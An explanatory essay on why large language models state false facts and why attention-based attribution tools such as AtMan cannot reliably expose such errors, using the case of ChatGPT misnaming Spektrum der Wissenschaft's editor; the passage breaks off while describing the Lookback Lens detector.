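# Hallucination in large language models and why attention-based explanations do not prevent it

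## How a chat model produces a factual claim

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chat assistants are built on such models, and people use them to look up facts such as a capital, a birthday or the target of a drug. Many of the answers are right, but some are false and read exactly like the right ones. These false answers are usually called hallucinations, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) define in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* as plausible, confidently stated falsehoods. In November 2025 they asked three chat models what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".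 All three were wrong, and none abstained, for instance by answering "I don't know".

Developers train chat models in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text and predicts the next token at each position. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. An algorithm then adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into predictions, to reduce the penalty. The resulting model can continue text but is poor at conversation. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant, partly by using people's judgments of its answers, and also removes many false claims. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the model.

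### From a prompt to the next token

Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", whose correct continuation is "Apple". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced prompts of this kind through two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Both are transformers, the design behind practically all chat models. The program first cuts the text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 in this GPT-2 and 28 in GPT-J, and every layer adds two things to each of them:

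new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

At each position, attention draws information from other tokens in the input, which in these models can only be earlier ones. It is the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, passing its vector through two large tables of weights.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position (here the one for "by") into a score for each token in the vocabulary. It exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks either the most probable token or a random one, with a draw that favours the more probable tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours them. The program appends the chosen token to the text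 and repeats the process for the next one.

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" doesn't contain the answer, "Apple", so the model must draw it from its weights. Geva and colleagues studied how this happens by blocking attention between chosen positions and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. From these and further interventions, they inferred three steps. Early feed-forward layers add information associated with the subject to the representation of the last token of its name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", moves to the final position. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the associated item that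 fits the relation.

Translating the subject's vector back into vocabulary also showed what it had accumulated. For Joe Montana, the top tokens included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The vector holds associations with the subject, and some of them would make false answers.

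Experiments on a model's weights also show that the mechanism that retrieves a true fact can retrieve a false one just as readily. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added noise to the subject of a prompt, then restored single pieces of the computation to see which brought back the right answer. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of probability on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. They then rewrote facts by changing one feed-forward layer, for example to move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. On 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) prefers the term "feature recall" to "factual recall", partly because the link from "Michael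 Jordan" to "basketball" is, in the simplest case, a single weight, and training can form wrong links too.

The description of feed-forward layers as storing facts and attention as fetching them is a decent first approximation, but it does not hold for every model. Geva and colleagues tested only models that are small by present standards, and only on prompts the models completed correctly. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 17 models. They found the feed-forward pattern in the GPT and LLaMA families, but in models based on Qwen the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall.

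Suppose a user asks who edited a magazine, and the answer begins "The editor was". That construction is common in training text, so the model assigns it a high probability after such a question, whichever name comes next. The program must then pick a token to begin the name, and the printed name looks the same whether the leading candidate had a probability of 95% or 15%. The program can produce "I don't know" instead, but only by selecting those tokens over the familiar opening. Once it outputs the first piece of a wrong name, that piece becomes part of the input, and the surname and any supporting detail build on it. Many names and dates, unlike grammar, do not follow patterns that recur throughout training text, and Kalai and colleagues identify this as the statistical origin of false facts.

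### Supplied text and stored knowledge

A fact in a model's answer can come from supplied text or from stored knowledge. Supplied text consists of the user's message, any document pasted into it, and any documents added by retrieval, the step in which a system fetches documents, often by web search, and puts them into the input. Stored knowledge is the set of facts that the model can produce from its weights without finding them in its input. A reader cannot tell from the finished sentence which source the fact came from.

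Researchers separate the model's memory from the context by making the two contradict each other. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models about 47,000 prompts covering 218 countries, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", with smaller sets on athletes, authors, companies and official languages. On capitals, the models gave the stored answer 30% of the time on average. Larger models did so more often, partly because some of the small ones had no stored answer to give. GPT-2, for example, could not name any book's author correctly even without a contradicting sentence.

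Whether a model follows the text or its weights depends as much on the wording of the prompt as on the model, so a result from one template is weak evidence. Opening the final sentence with "Of course" instead of using the question-and-answer format changed the rate of stored answers in one Qwen model by 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 80). Post-training raised the rate by about 21 points in one model family and lowered it by about 13 in another. In a mid-sized Pythia model, placing a passage on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of "London"-type answers from 29% to 93%, but in other families such padding often had the opposite effect.

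Irrelevant text can also keep a model from using a stored answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues on six models. When a passage preceded a question the models had answered correctly without one, they disregarded that answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Instructions help only partly. In *Task Matters* (2025), models used both stored knowledge and the text even in tasks that called for only one of them.

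Whether a model should rely on its training or on the text it is given depends on the case. Argentina were football world champions until the 2026 final, so a model trained before then needs to follow a supplied report that Spain beat them. But a model that readily follows supplied text will also repeat a falsehood that somebody has planted there.

### Truth and grounding

According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, the term "hallucination" first appeared in work on sharpening low-resolution images, where users wanted the invented detail. Researchers on text generation then used it for output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". Open-ended chat often has no source content, so the term came to cover false claims about the world as well.

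Researchers classify hallucinations with two pairs of terms, faithfulness versus factuality and intrinsic versus extrinsic, but the pairs do not correspond to each other and definitions vary between papers. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds something the source does not contain. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines it as a claim that the training data does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the categories are still unsettled. It is easier to ask separately whether a claim is true and whether the text the model received supports it. A claim supported by that text is called grounded.

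| | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| True | An article contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and the summary repeats it. | The prompt contains "The capital of Poland is London", and the model answers "Warsaw". |
| False | The prompt contains "The capital of Poland is London", and the model answers "London". | An article is about Paris, and the summary adds that the city has Europe's largest rainforest. |

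Kalai and colleagues' definition counts false claims as hallucinations, while a faithfulness definition counts ungrounded ones, so only the rainforest claim is a hallucination under both. "London" is false, but the model copied it faithfully, so the remedy is a better text. "Warsaw" is correct but would mislead a user who wanted to know what the prompt contained. A contextual hallucination is a claim, true or false, that a model presents as coming from a supplied text that does not support it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a proposal by Augenstein and colleagues to keep "hallucination" for mismatches with the evidence that the model was supposed to use, because checking a claim against that evidence, unlike checking its truth, does not require an outside authority. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) uses a broader definition that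 counts even a true statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it. Outsiders can hardly apply that standard to a model whose training data is secret.

False claims also have different causes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When a model is asked for the drug's target several times in identical words, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. The paper uses "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, not for errors that a model repeats consistently because its training text contained them.

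Others prefer "confabulation" for the whole phenomenon. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. Confabulation is the production of a false memory with no intent to deceive, which they find more accurate, though they admit that fewer people know the word. A group of philosophers prefers "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of speech indifferent to truth. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, they argue that "hallucination" risks shifting blame from the people who make and use these programs. They also argue that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true, which is a fair description of the token-by-token loop. But they further suggest that there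 is little reason to connect the outputs to any internal representation, which fits badly with the editing experiments of Meng and colleagues. By their own account, "bullshit" also covers true outputs, so the term cannot distinguish "Warsaw" from "London". Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words even as metaphors, because they think such metaphors should not come from the human mind, but "hallucination" remains in common use.

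### What a transparency method can inspect

"Explainable AI" covers tools that examine quite different things. AtMan, the subject of Scientific American's *New Tool Reveals How AI Makes Decisions*, measures the influence of words in the prompt, and it could not explain why ChatGPT had named as a German magazine's editor in chief a man who never worked there. An investigator with a false claim in hand has four possible objects of study, and each answers its own question:

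- The input: which parts of the text that the model received contributed most to this answer?
- The internal computation: which steps between input and output, including recall from the weights, produced it?
- The training data: which documents shaped the weights in a way that made this claim likely?
- The cited sources: do the pages to which the answer refers exist, and do they support the claim?

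## Why an attention map cannot expose the wrong editor

In 2023, a journalist at Spektrum der Wissenschaft, the German-language sister publication of Scientific American, asked ChatGPT to name Spektrum's editor in chief. ChatGPT replied that its latest information ran until 2021, that "at that time Dr. Florian Freistetter was the editor-in-chief", and that this might have changed since. The journalist explained in the resulting Scientific American article that Spektrum carries a lot of Freistetter's work, but that he was never on its staff.

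Daniel Lingenhöhl was the editor of Spektrum der Wissenschaft in 2021. Carsten Könneker had run the magazine from 2010 to 2019, and in October 2019 the departing editor of its sister title Gehirn&Geist introduced Lingenhöhl to readers as the next editor of Gehirn&Geist. Author Wars' catalogue entry *Spektrum der Wissenschaft, #6.21* lists him as chief editor of issue 6 of 2021, with Hartwig Hanser as director of the editorial board. Author Wars is an outside site, but the magazine's own guides for advertisers, *2024 SdW Mediadaten* and *2026 SdW Mediadaten*, also name Lingenhöhl.

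The caveat about 2021 made ChatGPT's answer look careful, but it covered only the risk that the information was out of date. A reader who took it seriously would have checked whether Freistetter had since left the job, when he had never held it.

Freistetter often appears in the magazine, so his name and the magazine's probably occur together in a lot of text. Training could have linked the two without linking him to any particular job there, and that link may have been enough to produce his name when the answer needed one. The vector for Sukarno, which held "Bangkok" alongside "Jakarta", shows that such loose associations exist in smaller models, but this explanation of ChatGPT's error is still a guess.

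AtMan, the tool that the article presents, could not explain the error, and the reason lies in what it computes.

### How AtMan scores the words of a prompt

*ATMAN* (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023), short for "attention manipulation", presents a method of input attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to a given output. The scores form a relevance map, which software usually displays by highlighting words. Several of the researchers worked at Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company with its own language model, Luminous.

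Earlier attribution methods were hard to run on large models. Gradient methods run the model once and then work backwards through its layers to find how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. This requires storing intermediate results, which takes almost twice as much memory as running the model alone. Perturbation methods change the input slightly and observe the output. They need hardly any extra memory, but two well-known ones, LIME and SHAP, would take several hundred thousand runs of the model. AtMan is also a perturbation method, but it changes how much attention each token receives inside the model instead of changing the prompt, so it needs only one run per token.

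To see what AtMan changes, it helps to look at attention more closely. At every position the model computes a query vector, and for every token it also computes a key vector and a value vector. The score that a position gives to a token is the dot product of the position's query and the token's key, divided by the square root of d, the length of these vectors. With all the queries in a matrix Q and all the keys in a matrix K, the scores are:

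H = QKᵀ / √d

A row of H holds the scores that one position gives to all the tokens, and a column holds the scores that one token receives from all the positions. The softmax function turns each row into shares that add up to one, just as it turns the model's vocabulary scores into probabilities at the end. Each position then takes an average of the value vectors, weighted by its shares. Each layer runs this operation several times in parallel, in units called heads.

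To measure token i, AtMan multiplies column i by 1 − f before the softmax, in every head of every layer:

new column i = (1 − f) × old column i

Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9 after trying a range of values on a sample of images, and kept that setting for text. This shrinks the token's scores to a tenth of their size and leaves the other scores and the value vectors unchanged. Changing a single layer worked less well, which they suspect is because each layer adds its output to the old vector, so information about the token can still get through elsewhere.

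Suppose a position gives three tokens the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the first token gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67, of the attention. When AtMan suppresses that token, its score drops to 0.2, its exponential to 1.22 and its share to 0.25, and the other two tokens gain the share it loses. The third and fourth rows below repeat the calculation with a first score of −2.

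| Scores | Shares of attention |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 0.2, 1, 0 (first token suppressed) | 0.25, 0.55, 0.20 |
| −2, 1, 0 | 0.04, 0.71, 0.26 |
| −0.2, 1, 0 (first token "suppressed") | 0.18, 0.60, 0.22 |

When a score is negative, the same factor increases attention instead of reducing it. A tenth of −2 is −0.2, which is higher, so the token AtMan was supposed to suppress gets about five times as much attention as before. Nothing in the formula prevents this, and how much it matters depends on how many scores are negative in a given model.

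In an appendix, Deiseroth and colleagues discuss a related weakness. A score of zero still gets a share of attention, because the exponential of zero is one, so even f = 1 would not remove a token. They tried adding the logarithm of a factor to the score instead of multiplying the score. Adding the logarithm of 0.1, for instance, divides the exponential by ten whatever the sign of the score. This worked slightly better when they suppressed tokens one at a time but slightly worse with the part of their method that suppresses similar tokens as a group, and they kept the multiplication.

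If the information behind an output appears in two places in the input, suppressing only one changes little, because the model can still use the other. When AtMan tests a token, it therefore also suppresses other tokens whose initial vectors are very similar. This matters most for images, where an object such as a panda covers many patches.

After each manipulation, AtMan checks what happened to the output under investigation, called the target. The measure is the same penalty that developers use in pretraining, the negative logarithm of the target's probability, also called cross-entropy. A token's relevance is the rise in cross-entropy when AtMan suppresses it. If p is the target's probability in the ordinary run and pᵢ its probability with token i suppressed, this comes to:

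relevance of token i = (−ln pᵢ) − (−ln p) = ln (p / pᵢ)

For a target of several tokens, AtMan takes the average. A prompt of n tokens requires n such runs and yields one number per token. A token with a positive number supported the target, and one with a negative number worked against it.

The paper's example is "Ben likes to eat burgers and", with "fries" as the target. Without suppression, the cross-entropy of "fries" is 1.72, or a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers", so that the model can hardly attend to it, produces the highest score, 14.2. This score could be either the new cross-entropy or the increase, but in both cases the probability of "fries" falls to less than one in a million.

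Aleph Alpha's *Explainability*, part of the documentation for Luminous, includes an example of a negative relevance score. Given "I am French. My favourite food is", Luminous continued with "cheese", and "French" had the highest score, 1.214. Given "I am French and a programmer. My favourite food is", it continued with "pizza". Now "French" scored −1.025, meaning it made "pizza" less likely, while "programmer" scored 0.349.

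These scores reflect real causes in the model, because the same manipulation also changes what it writes. In Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)*, the model is given a prompt about a man called Lucas who likes soccer and basketball, and it writes that he will play soccer today. When attention to "soccer" is suppressed, it writes that he plays basketball with his friends. A negative f increases attention to a word, and the company presents both suppressing and increasing attention as ways to steer a model.

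Even in these easy cases, the map shows that "French" led to "cheese" but not why the two go together. The journalist made the same point about a prompt that Luminous completed with "fries and salad". AtMan traced the completion to words such as "burger", but could not show how Luminous came to connect burgers with fries, because that connection comes from training.

### Tests on answers that stand in the text

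Deiseroth and colleagues tested AtMan on text using GPT-J and the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Their version has 536 paragraphs and 107,785 questions, each labeled with the answer's location in the paragraph. The model received a paragraph and a question, and each attribution method had to find the words that contained the answer. Paragraphs averaged about 153 tokens, and answers averaged 3.4.

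Precision here is the share of the total relevance that falls on the labelled words, averaged over the questions. The second column gives the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.

| Method | Mean precision | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Input times gradient | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method for transformers | 72.7 | 77.5 |
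| AtMan | 73.7 | 81.8 |

AtMan came first, but only one point ahead of the method by Hila Chefer and colleagues in the plain average. Chefer's method scored slightly higher than AtMan's 93.4 on recall, which measures how strongly a method highlights the labelled words. Deiseroth and colleagues point out that high recall is not hard to reach with answers this short.

AtMan's main advantage is that it needs only about as much memory as an ordinary run of the model. Chefer's method needs more than twice as much and, even with memory savings, did not fit a model of 34 billion weights into 80 gigabytes. But AtMan is slower. In one realistic test, it took between one and three seconds of computing to explain an image, about ten times as long as Chefer's method. Processing tokens in parallel or suppressing whole sentences at once can reduce that time.

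They also tried an older method, attention rollout, which combines the model's attention weights across layers without changing the model. This is closer to what people usually mean by an attention map. They had to adapt the method because it was designed for a different type of transformer, and it then reached a precision of 23.1 and a recall of 53.4. Looking at where a model attends is thus a much poorer guide to the source of its answer than changing the attention and measuring the effect.

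All of these numbers come from questions whose answers appear in the paragraph. Deiseroth and colleagues chose such material to separate the quality of the maps from the quality of the model's reasoning. That is sensible for comparing attribution methods, but the benchmark does not test answers from stored knowledge, let alone false ones, so AtMan's precision of 73.7 does not estimate how often it would catch a hallucination.

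One illustration in the paper goes beyond the benchmark by asking four questions about an employment contract, split into about 50 passages. For the hourly pay, the map highlights the passage that gives the figure as $10. For the country, it highlights a passage that mentions the laws of Michigan but doesn't name the United States. The model has to know that Michigan is a US state, and the map cannot show that knowledge. The fourth question, how many wheels a bike has, can't be answered from the contract, and the paper reports that AtMan handled this question correctly. The answer is still "two", so a map can show no support for an answer that is true.

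### Applying the method to the editor question

If OpenAI had run AtMan on the journalist's question, the map for Freistetter's first name would have covered the question and ChatGPT's reply up to "at that time Dr." AtMan would have suppressed each of these tokens in turn and recorded how far the probability of "Florian" fell.

"Editor" and "Spektrum" would probably score high. Without "Spektrum" nothing in the question would identify the magazine, and without "editor" the model would be less likely to name a person. "Dr." might contribute too. But Freistetter's name was not in the question, so AtMan has no token to suppress that would show where the name came from. The map has one entry for each input token and none for the weights. AtMan uses the same weights in the ordinary run and in every manipulated run, and records only what changes between them.

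Suppose ChatGPT had answered "Daniel Lingenhöhl". That name was not in the question either, so it would also have had to come from the weights. The answer would have depended just as much on "editor" and "Spektrum", and even "Dr." fits, because Lingenhöhl has that title too. The attention maps for the right and wrong names could therefore look the same.

The map would not show how confident the model was, either. Relevance is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so it does not depend on the starting probability. If suppressing "Spektrum" reduces the probability of a name from 40% to 0.4%, the relevance is ln 100, or 4.6. A reduction from 4% to 0.04% gives the same relevance. A name that the model strongly favoured and one that it picked from many weak candidates can therefore get identical scores, although the difference would help anyone deciding whether to believe the answer.

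The map would be even less helpful for the surname. By then "Florian" is part of the input, and it is probably the main reason "Freistetter" is likely. AtMan would correctly trace the false surname to the first name, which ChatGPT itself had just written.

A map might still contain a hint. If "Freistetter" came up because the name often appears near the magazine's, suppressing "editor" might lower its probability only a little, whereas a model that had stored the real editor would depend on that word. An investigator would have to establish this pattern on many questions with known answers before using a single map as evidence. Even then, the map would only be evidence of how the model used the question, and the investigator would still have to check Freistetter's career.

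Researchers would have to search the model's internal computation or its training text to find where the name came from. They also disagree about what attribution scores mean in general, but an attention map could not expose the wrong editor even if they agreed.

Nobody appears to have run this test. The Scientific American article presented AtMan as a way for systems such as ChatGPT to explain their outputs. In principle it should work on ChatGPT, since Deiseroth and colleagues found that it suits chat-trained models particularly well. But AtMan has to change scores inside every layer. ChatGPT users could only send text and read the reply, and OpenAI had not released the model's weights, so outsiders could not apply it. The paper's experiments used models whose internals the researchers could access, such as GPT-J.

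An outsider could instead have changed the question, for example by inserting the name of another magazine. They could also have repeated the original question, because ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt can vary. Several different editors in ten attempts would have suggested an arbitrary guess, whereas if all ten answers had been Freistetter, the link in the weights was probably strong. The article quotes only one answer, so it is unclear which this was.

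### A correct answer that the map flags

Aleph Alpha built AtMan into Luminous in April 2023, and its documentation includes a section on detecting hallucinations. The example is a prompt that tells the model to answer a question from a supplied passage. According to the passage, Romulus and his twin brother Remus founded Rome on April 21, 753 BC. In one version the question is in which country Rome is located, and Luminous answers "Italy". In the other the question is in which month Rome was founded, and it answers "April". The explanation tool gave the parts of the prompt these scores:

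| Part of the prompt | Relevance for "Italy" | Relevance for "April" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use the context | 0.216 | 0.276 |
| Passage about Romulus and Remus | −0.181 | 0.85 |
| Question | 3.710 | 2.205 |
| "A:" | 0.110 | 0.776 |

For "April", the passage scores clearly above zero, and Aleph Alpha concludes that the answer comes from the text. For "Italy", the score is slightly negative, so the passage did not help and may have made the answer a little less likely. The company takes this as a sign that the answer "is hallucinated". The passage doesn't name the country, but the answer is still correct because Rome is in Italy.

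The prompt instructed the model to use the context, but "Italy" did not come from there. The answer is therefore ungrounded, like "Warsaw" in the prompt about Poland, but it is correct. Low context relevance is a sign that an answer did not come from the text, and a reader who takes it as a sign of falsehood will reject a correct answer.

The opposite mistake is just as possible. A model that reads "The capital of Poland is London" and answers "London" depends heavily on that sentence, so AtMan should give the sentence high relevance. This false answer would pass under the rule that Aleph Alpha applied to "April".

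Low relevance doesn't prove that the text lacks support for the answer. Suppose the passage had included the sentence "Rome is the capital of Italy". Luminous evidently could answer "Italy" without help, so suppressing the passage might hardly have changed the probability, and the passage might have scored low again. Relevance measures whether the output changes when the model can use the text less, and if the text and the weights agree, the model can get the answer from either. Grouping similar tokens doesn't solve this, because it covers only redundancy within the input.

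The "April" example also shows that users need a threshold, because even there the question scores 2.205, more than twice as much as the passage that contains the answer. Zero is therefore a natural boundary in this pair of examples, but two examples aren't enough to set a general threshold. That would require running the tool on many supported and unsupported answers and counting both kinds of mistake.

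### What Aleph Alpha promised

Aleph Alpha (2023) was far more confident in its press release of 13 April 2023 than in the documentation. It announced the "Successful prevention of hallucinations and results without a trustworthy source" and said that generative AI was now suitable for "information-critical areas" in law, healthcare and banking. The company named AtMan as the research behind the feature but gave no error rate. The Decoder's *German AI startup cracks chatbot black box* reported the announcement with few reservations.

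The journalist who had received the wrong editor was more cautious, writing that AtMan does not save language models from "wild hallucination". Patrick Schramowski of the Technical University of Darmstadt, one of AtMan's developers, was cautious too. He told the journalist that if the supplied content had hardly influenced an output, the model must have drawn it from its training data. "You should then check the results thoroughly," he said. This is sound advice. In the Rome example, somebody who trusted the label "hallucinated" without checking would throw away "Italy", which is correct.

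The press release also contains a narrower claim, which is reasonable. Jonas Andrulis, the company's founder and chief executive, said that many customers have verified internal knowledge and that Luminous could withhold outputs that had no matching trustworthy source. A company could put its own documents into the prompt, let the model answer, and measure how much each passage contributed. If no passage reached the threshold, the program would withhold the answer.

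On the editor question, such a filter would have blocked "Freistetter", because the journalist supplied no document and so no trusted passage could have supported the name. It would have blocked "Lingenhöhl" for the same reason. This loss is acceptable for a bank that wants answers only from its own contracts, since an unsupported answer is of little use to it even when true. In an assistant for general questions, the filter would also remove most correct answers, such as the capital of Poland and the number of wheels on a bike.

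The filter also requires the right document, and finding that document is much of the work of finding the answer. If the prompt had included the catalogue entry for the June 2021 issue, ChatGPT could have copied Lingenhöhl's name from it, and AtMan could have highlighted the line. That would have helped a reader check the answer quickly.

Even so, a high score would not guarantee that the model had used the entry correctly. The same line names Hartwig Hanser as director of the editorial board. A model that mixed up the two roles and answered "Hartwig Hanser" would have taken the name from the trusted source. Suppressing the entry would make that name much less likely, so the entry would score high and the filter would let the answer through. A reader could catch the mistake only by comparing the highlighted line with the answer.

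AtMan is better suited to questions about the input itself. Björn Deiseroth, its co-developer, gave the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to assess creditworthiness and wants to know whether an applicant's skin colour or gender affected the result. The applicant's data is the input and contains all the possible causes, so a map that scores each of them can answer the bank's question.

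## When attention tools catch an invented detail in a summary

A summary should contain only what its source supports. When a model invents a detail, the text that should support it is in the input, so an attribution method can score that text. Attention tools therefore have a better chance of catching an invented detail in a summary than an invented name for Spektrum's editor.

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, summarised a news article and included a sum of "$100m (£64m)" that appears nowhere in it. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to illustrate a detector that works only from attention weights. The detector gave low scores to candidate passages with invented content, and a program that kept the highest-scoring candidates produced a summary that matched the article.

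A relevance map is a different kind of tool, and it can easily mislead somebody who is investigating an error like this one.

### Weight on the model's own words

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, constructs a case in which a model summarises a document and states a fact that the document doesn't contain. A practitioner runs an attribution method on the token that states the fact, where the input is the document followed by the summary so far. The relevance map puts most of the weight on the words just before the fact and little on the document. The practitioner concludes that the document played no part and that the model made up the fact from its own words.

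The map doesn't support this conclusion. The earlier words in a sentence nearly always help predict the next word, and the model wrote those earlier words under the influence of the document. If a misread passage led the model to start a sentence about a payment, the map may attribute the amount that follows to the start of the sentence. The surname "Freistetter" raised the same problem, because AtMan would have traced it to "Florian". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating a score on generated tokens as evidence about the prompt.

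The difference is easier to see when a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every token can receive a score, most of the weight for "noir" falls on "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only tokens in the prompt can receive a score, the weight falls on "black". Both results are correct, but only the second shows which English word the model translated.

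Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes attribution scores should state five choices, which together make up the "contract". In the summary case they are:

| Choice | The practitioner's map | A map that answers the question about the document |
|---|---|---|
| Score: the number to explain | Log-probability of the false token | Log-probability of the false token |
| Conditioning: what stays fixed | Nothing | The summary up to the false token |
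| Output: the text to explain | The false token | The false token |
| Process: how the model generates | One token after another | One token after another |
| Eligible features: what can receive a score | The document and the summary so far | The document only |

The method keeps fixed text in the input but doesn't vary or score it. Even the map in the right-hand column is incomplete, because it covers only the document's influence on the false token once the preceding words are in place. If the document misled the model earlier, by leading it into the wrong sentence, the map can miss that influence. Nguyen's contract for longer spans helps by adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a sentence and attributing the total to the prompt.

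To measure how much these choices matter, Nguyen ran an open model, OLMoE-1B-7B, on 120 questions from the Natural Questions collection and let it write answers of up to 16 tokens. The attribution method was Integrated Gradients. It starts from a blank input, in which every token's vector is zero, and moves in small steps along a straight line to the real input. For each number xᵢ in the input, with baseline value x′ᵢ, it computes:

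score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient of the output with respect to xᵢ along the line

The scores should add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the blank one, a property called completeness.

When all tokens could receive attribution, the generated tokens received 29% of the total and the question received 25%, so most of the map does not show the question's influence. The system prompt, a block of standing instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to tokens that mark the chat format, largely to the first token, which carries no content.

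Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, which also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 means the same order, and on average only 56% of the five highest-ranked tokens were the same. Explaining a token's plain probability instead of its log-probability had a similar effect. Those rankings correlated at 0.47, although one number always rises with the other. So there are several defensible answers to which word of the question mattered most for a single token.

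These figures come from short answers and a single attribution method, so the 29% can't be applied to summaries. When a model writes a summary, the source is much longer than a question, and the text it has already written is much longer than a short answer.

The model's own earlier words affect what it writes next, so a map that highlights them may correctly show what influenced the next token. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which chat models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, so the improvement did not depend on the replacement being true. When asked for the fact on its own, the models gave the right answer in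 only 2 of the 111 cases.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before chat models became popular, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged the use of attention maps as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They shuffled a model's attention weights among the words of its input and checked whether the prediction changed. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues recount in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) that Jain and Wallace found very different attention weights could produce similar predictions. The weights also often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance.

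If two words have nearly the same value vector, the model can shift attention from one to the other with little change to the weighted average that attention produces. The attention map then highlights a different word, even though the prediction stays the same.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in the same year. According to Shilpika and colleagues' summary, they argued that attention's value as an explanation depends on what one means by "explanation" and how one tests it. This is a fair answer, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a map explains a prediction simply by showing where the weights are large. AtMan avoids part of the original criticism because it changes attention and measures the effect on the output.

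In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues published more general impossibility theorems, which cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, whether or not they use attention. Linear means that if the outputs of two models are added, their scores add up too. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. According to Nguyen, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such methods can do no better than random guessing on specific tasks, such as detecting whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

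Completeness alone guarantees little, even for a model with one input. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 5 as the input goes from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 1. Completeness requires the input's score to be 5. The score would be 5 whether a slight increase above 1 made the output rise further, stay flat or fall, so it doesn't show the effect of a small change.

The theorems show that these methods can fail, but a particular method may still work well on a particular model and task. The theorems also don't cover methods that lack one of the two properties, such as AtMan, whose scores don't have to add up to any particular total. A method that the theorems don't cover can still be useless for other reasons.

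In Nguyen's experiment, Integrated Gradients did not accurately account for the change in OLMoE's output. OLMoE's layers contain many alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and select a few for each token. The selection can change abruptly along the line from the blank input to the real one, and gradients don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps, the scores missed the true change in output by a median of 47%, or 17% when Nguyen froze the selection.

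The rankings were still useful. For 91% of the targets, removing the highest-ranked tokens reduced the output score more than removing tokens in random order. The best response to the theorems is to decide what the scores are for and then test them directly, as here, on cases where the answer is known.

### How Lookback Lens detects unsupported text

A detector doesn't have to explain anything. It only needs some measurement that tends to differ between supported and unsupported text. Chuang and colleagues suspected that a model hallucinates more when it attends less to the source and more to what it has just written. For each new token and each attention head, they compute:

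lookback ratio = S / (S + G)

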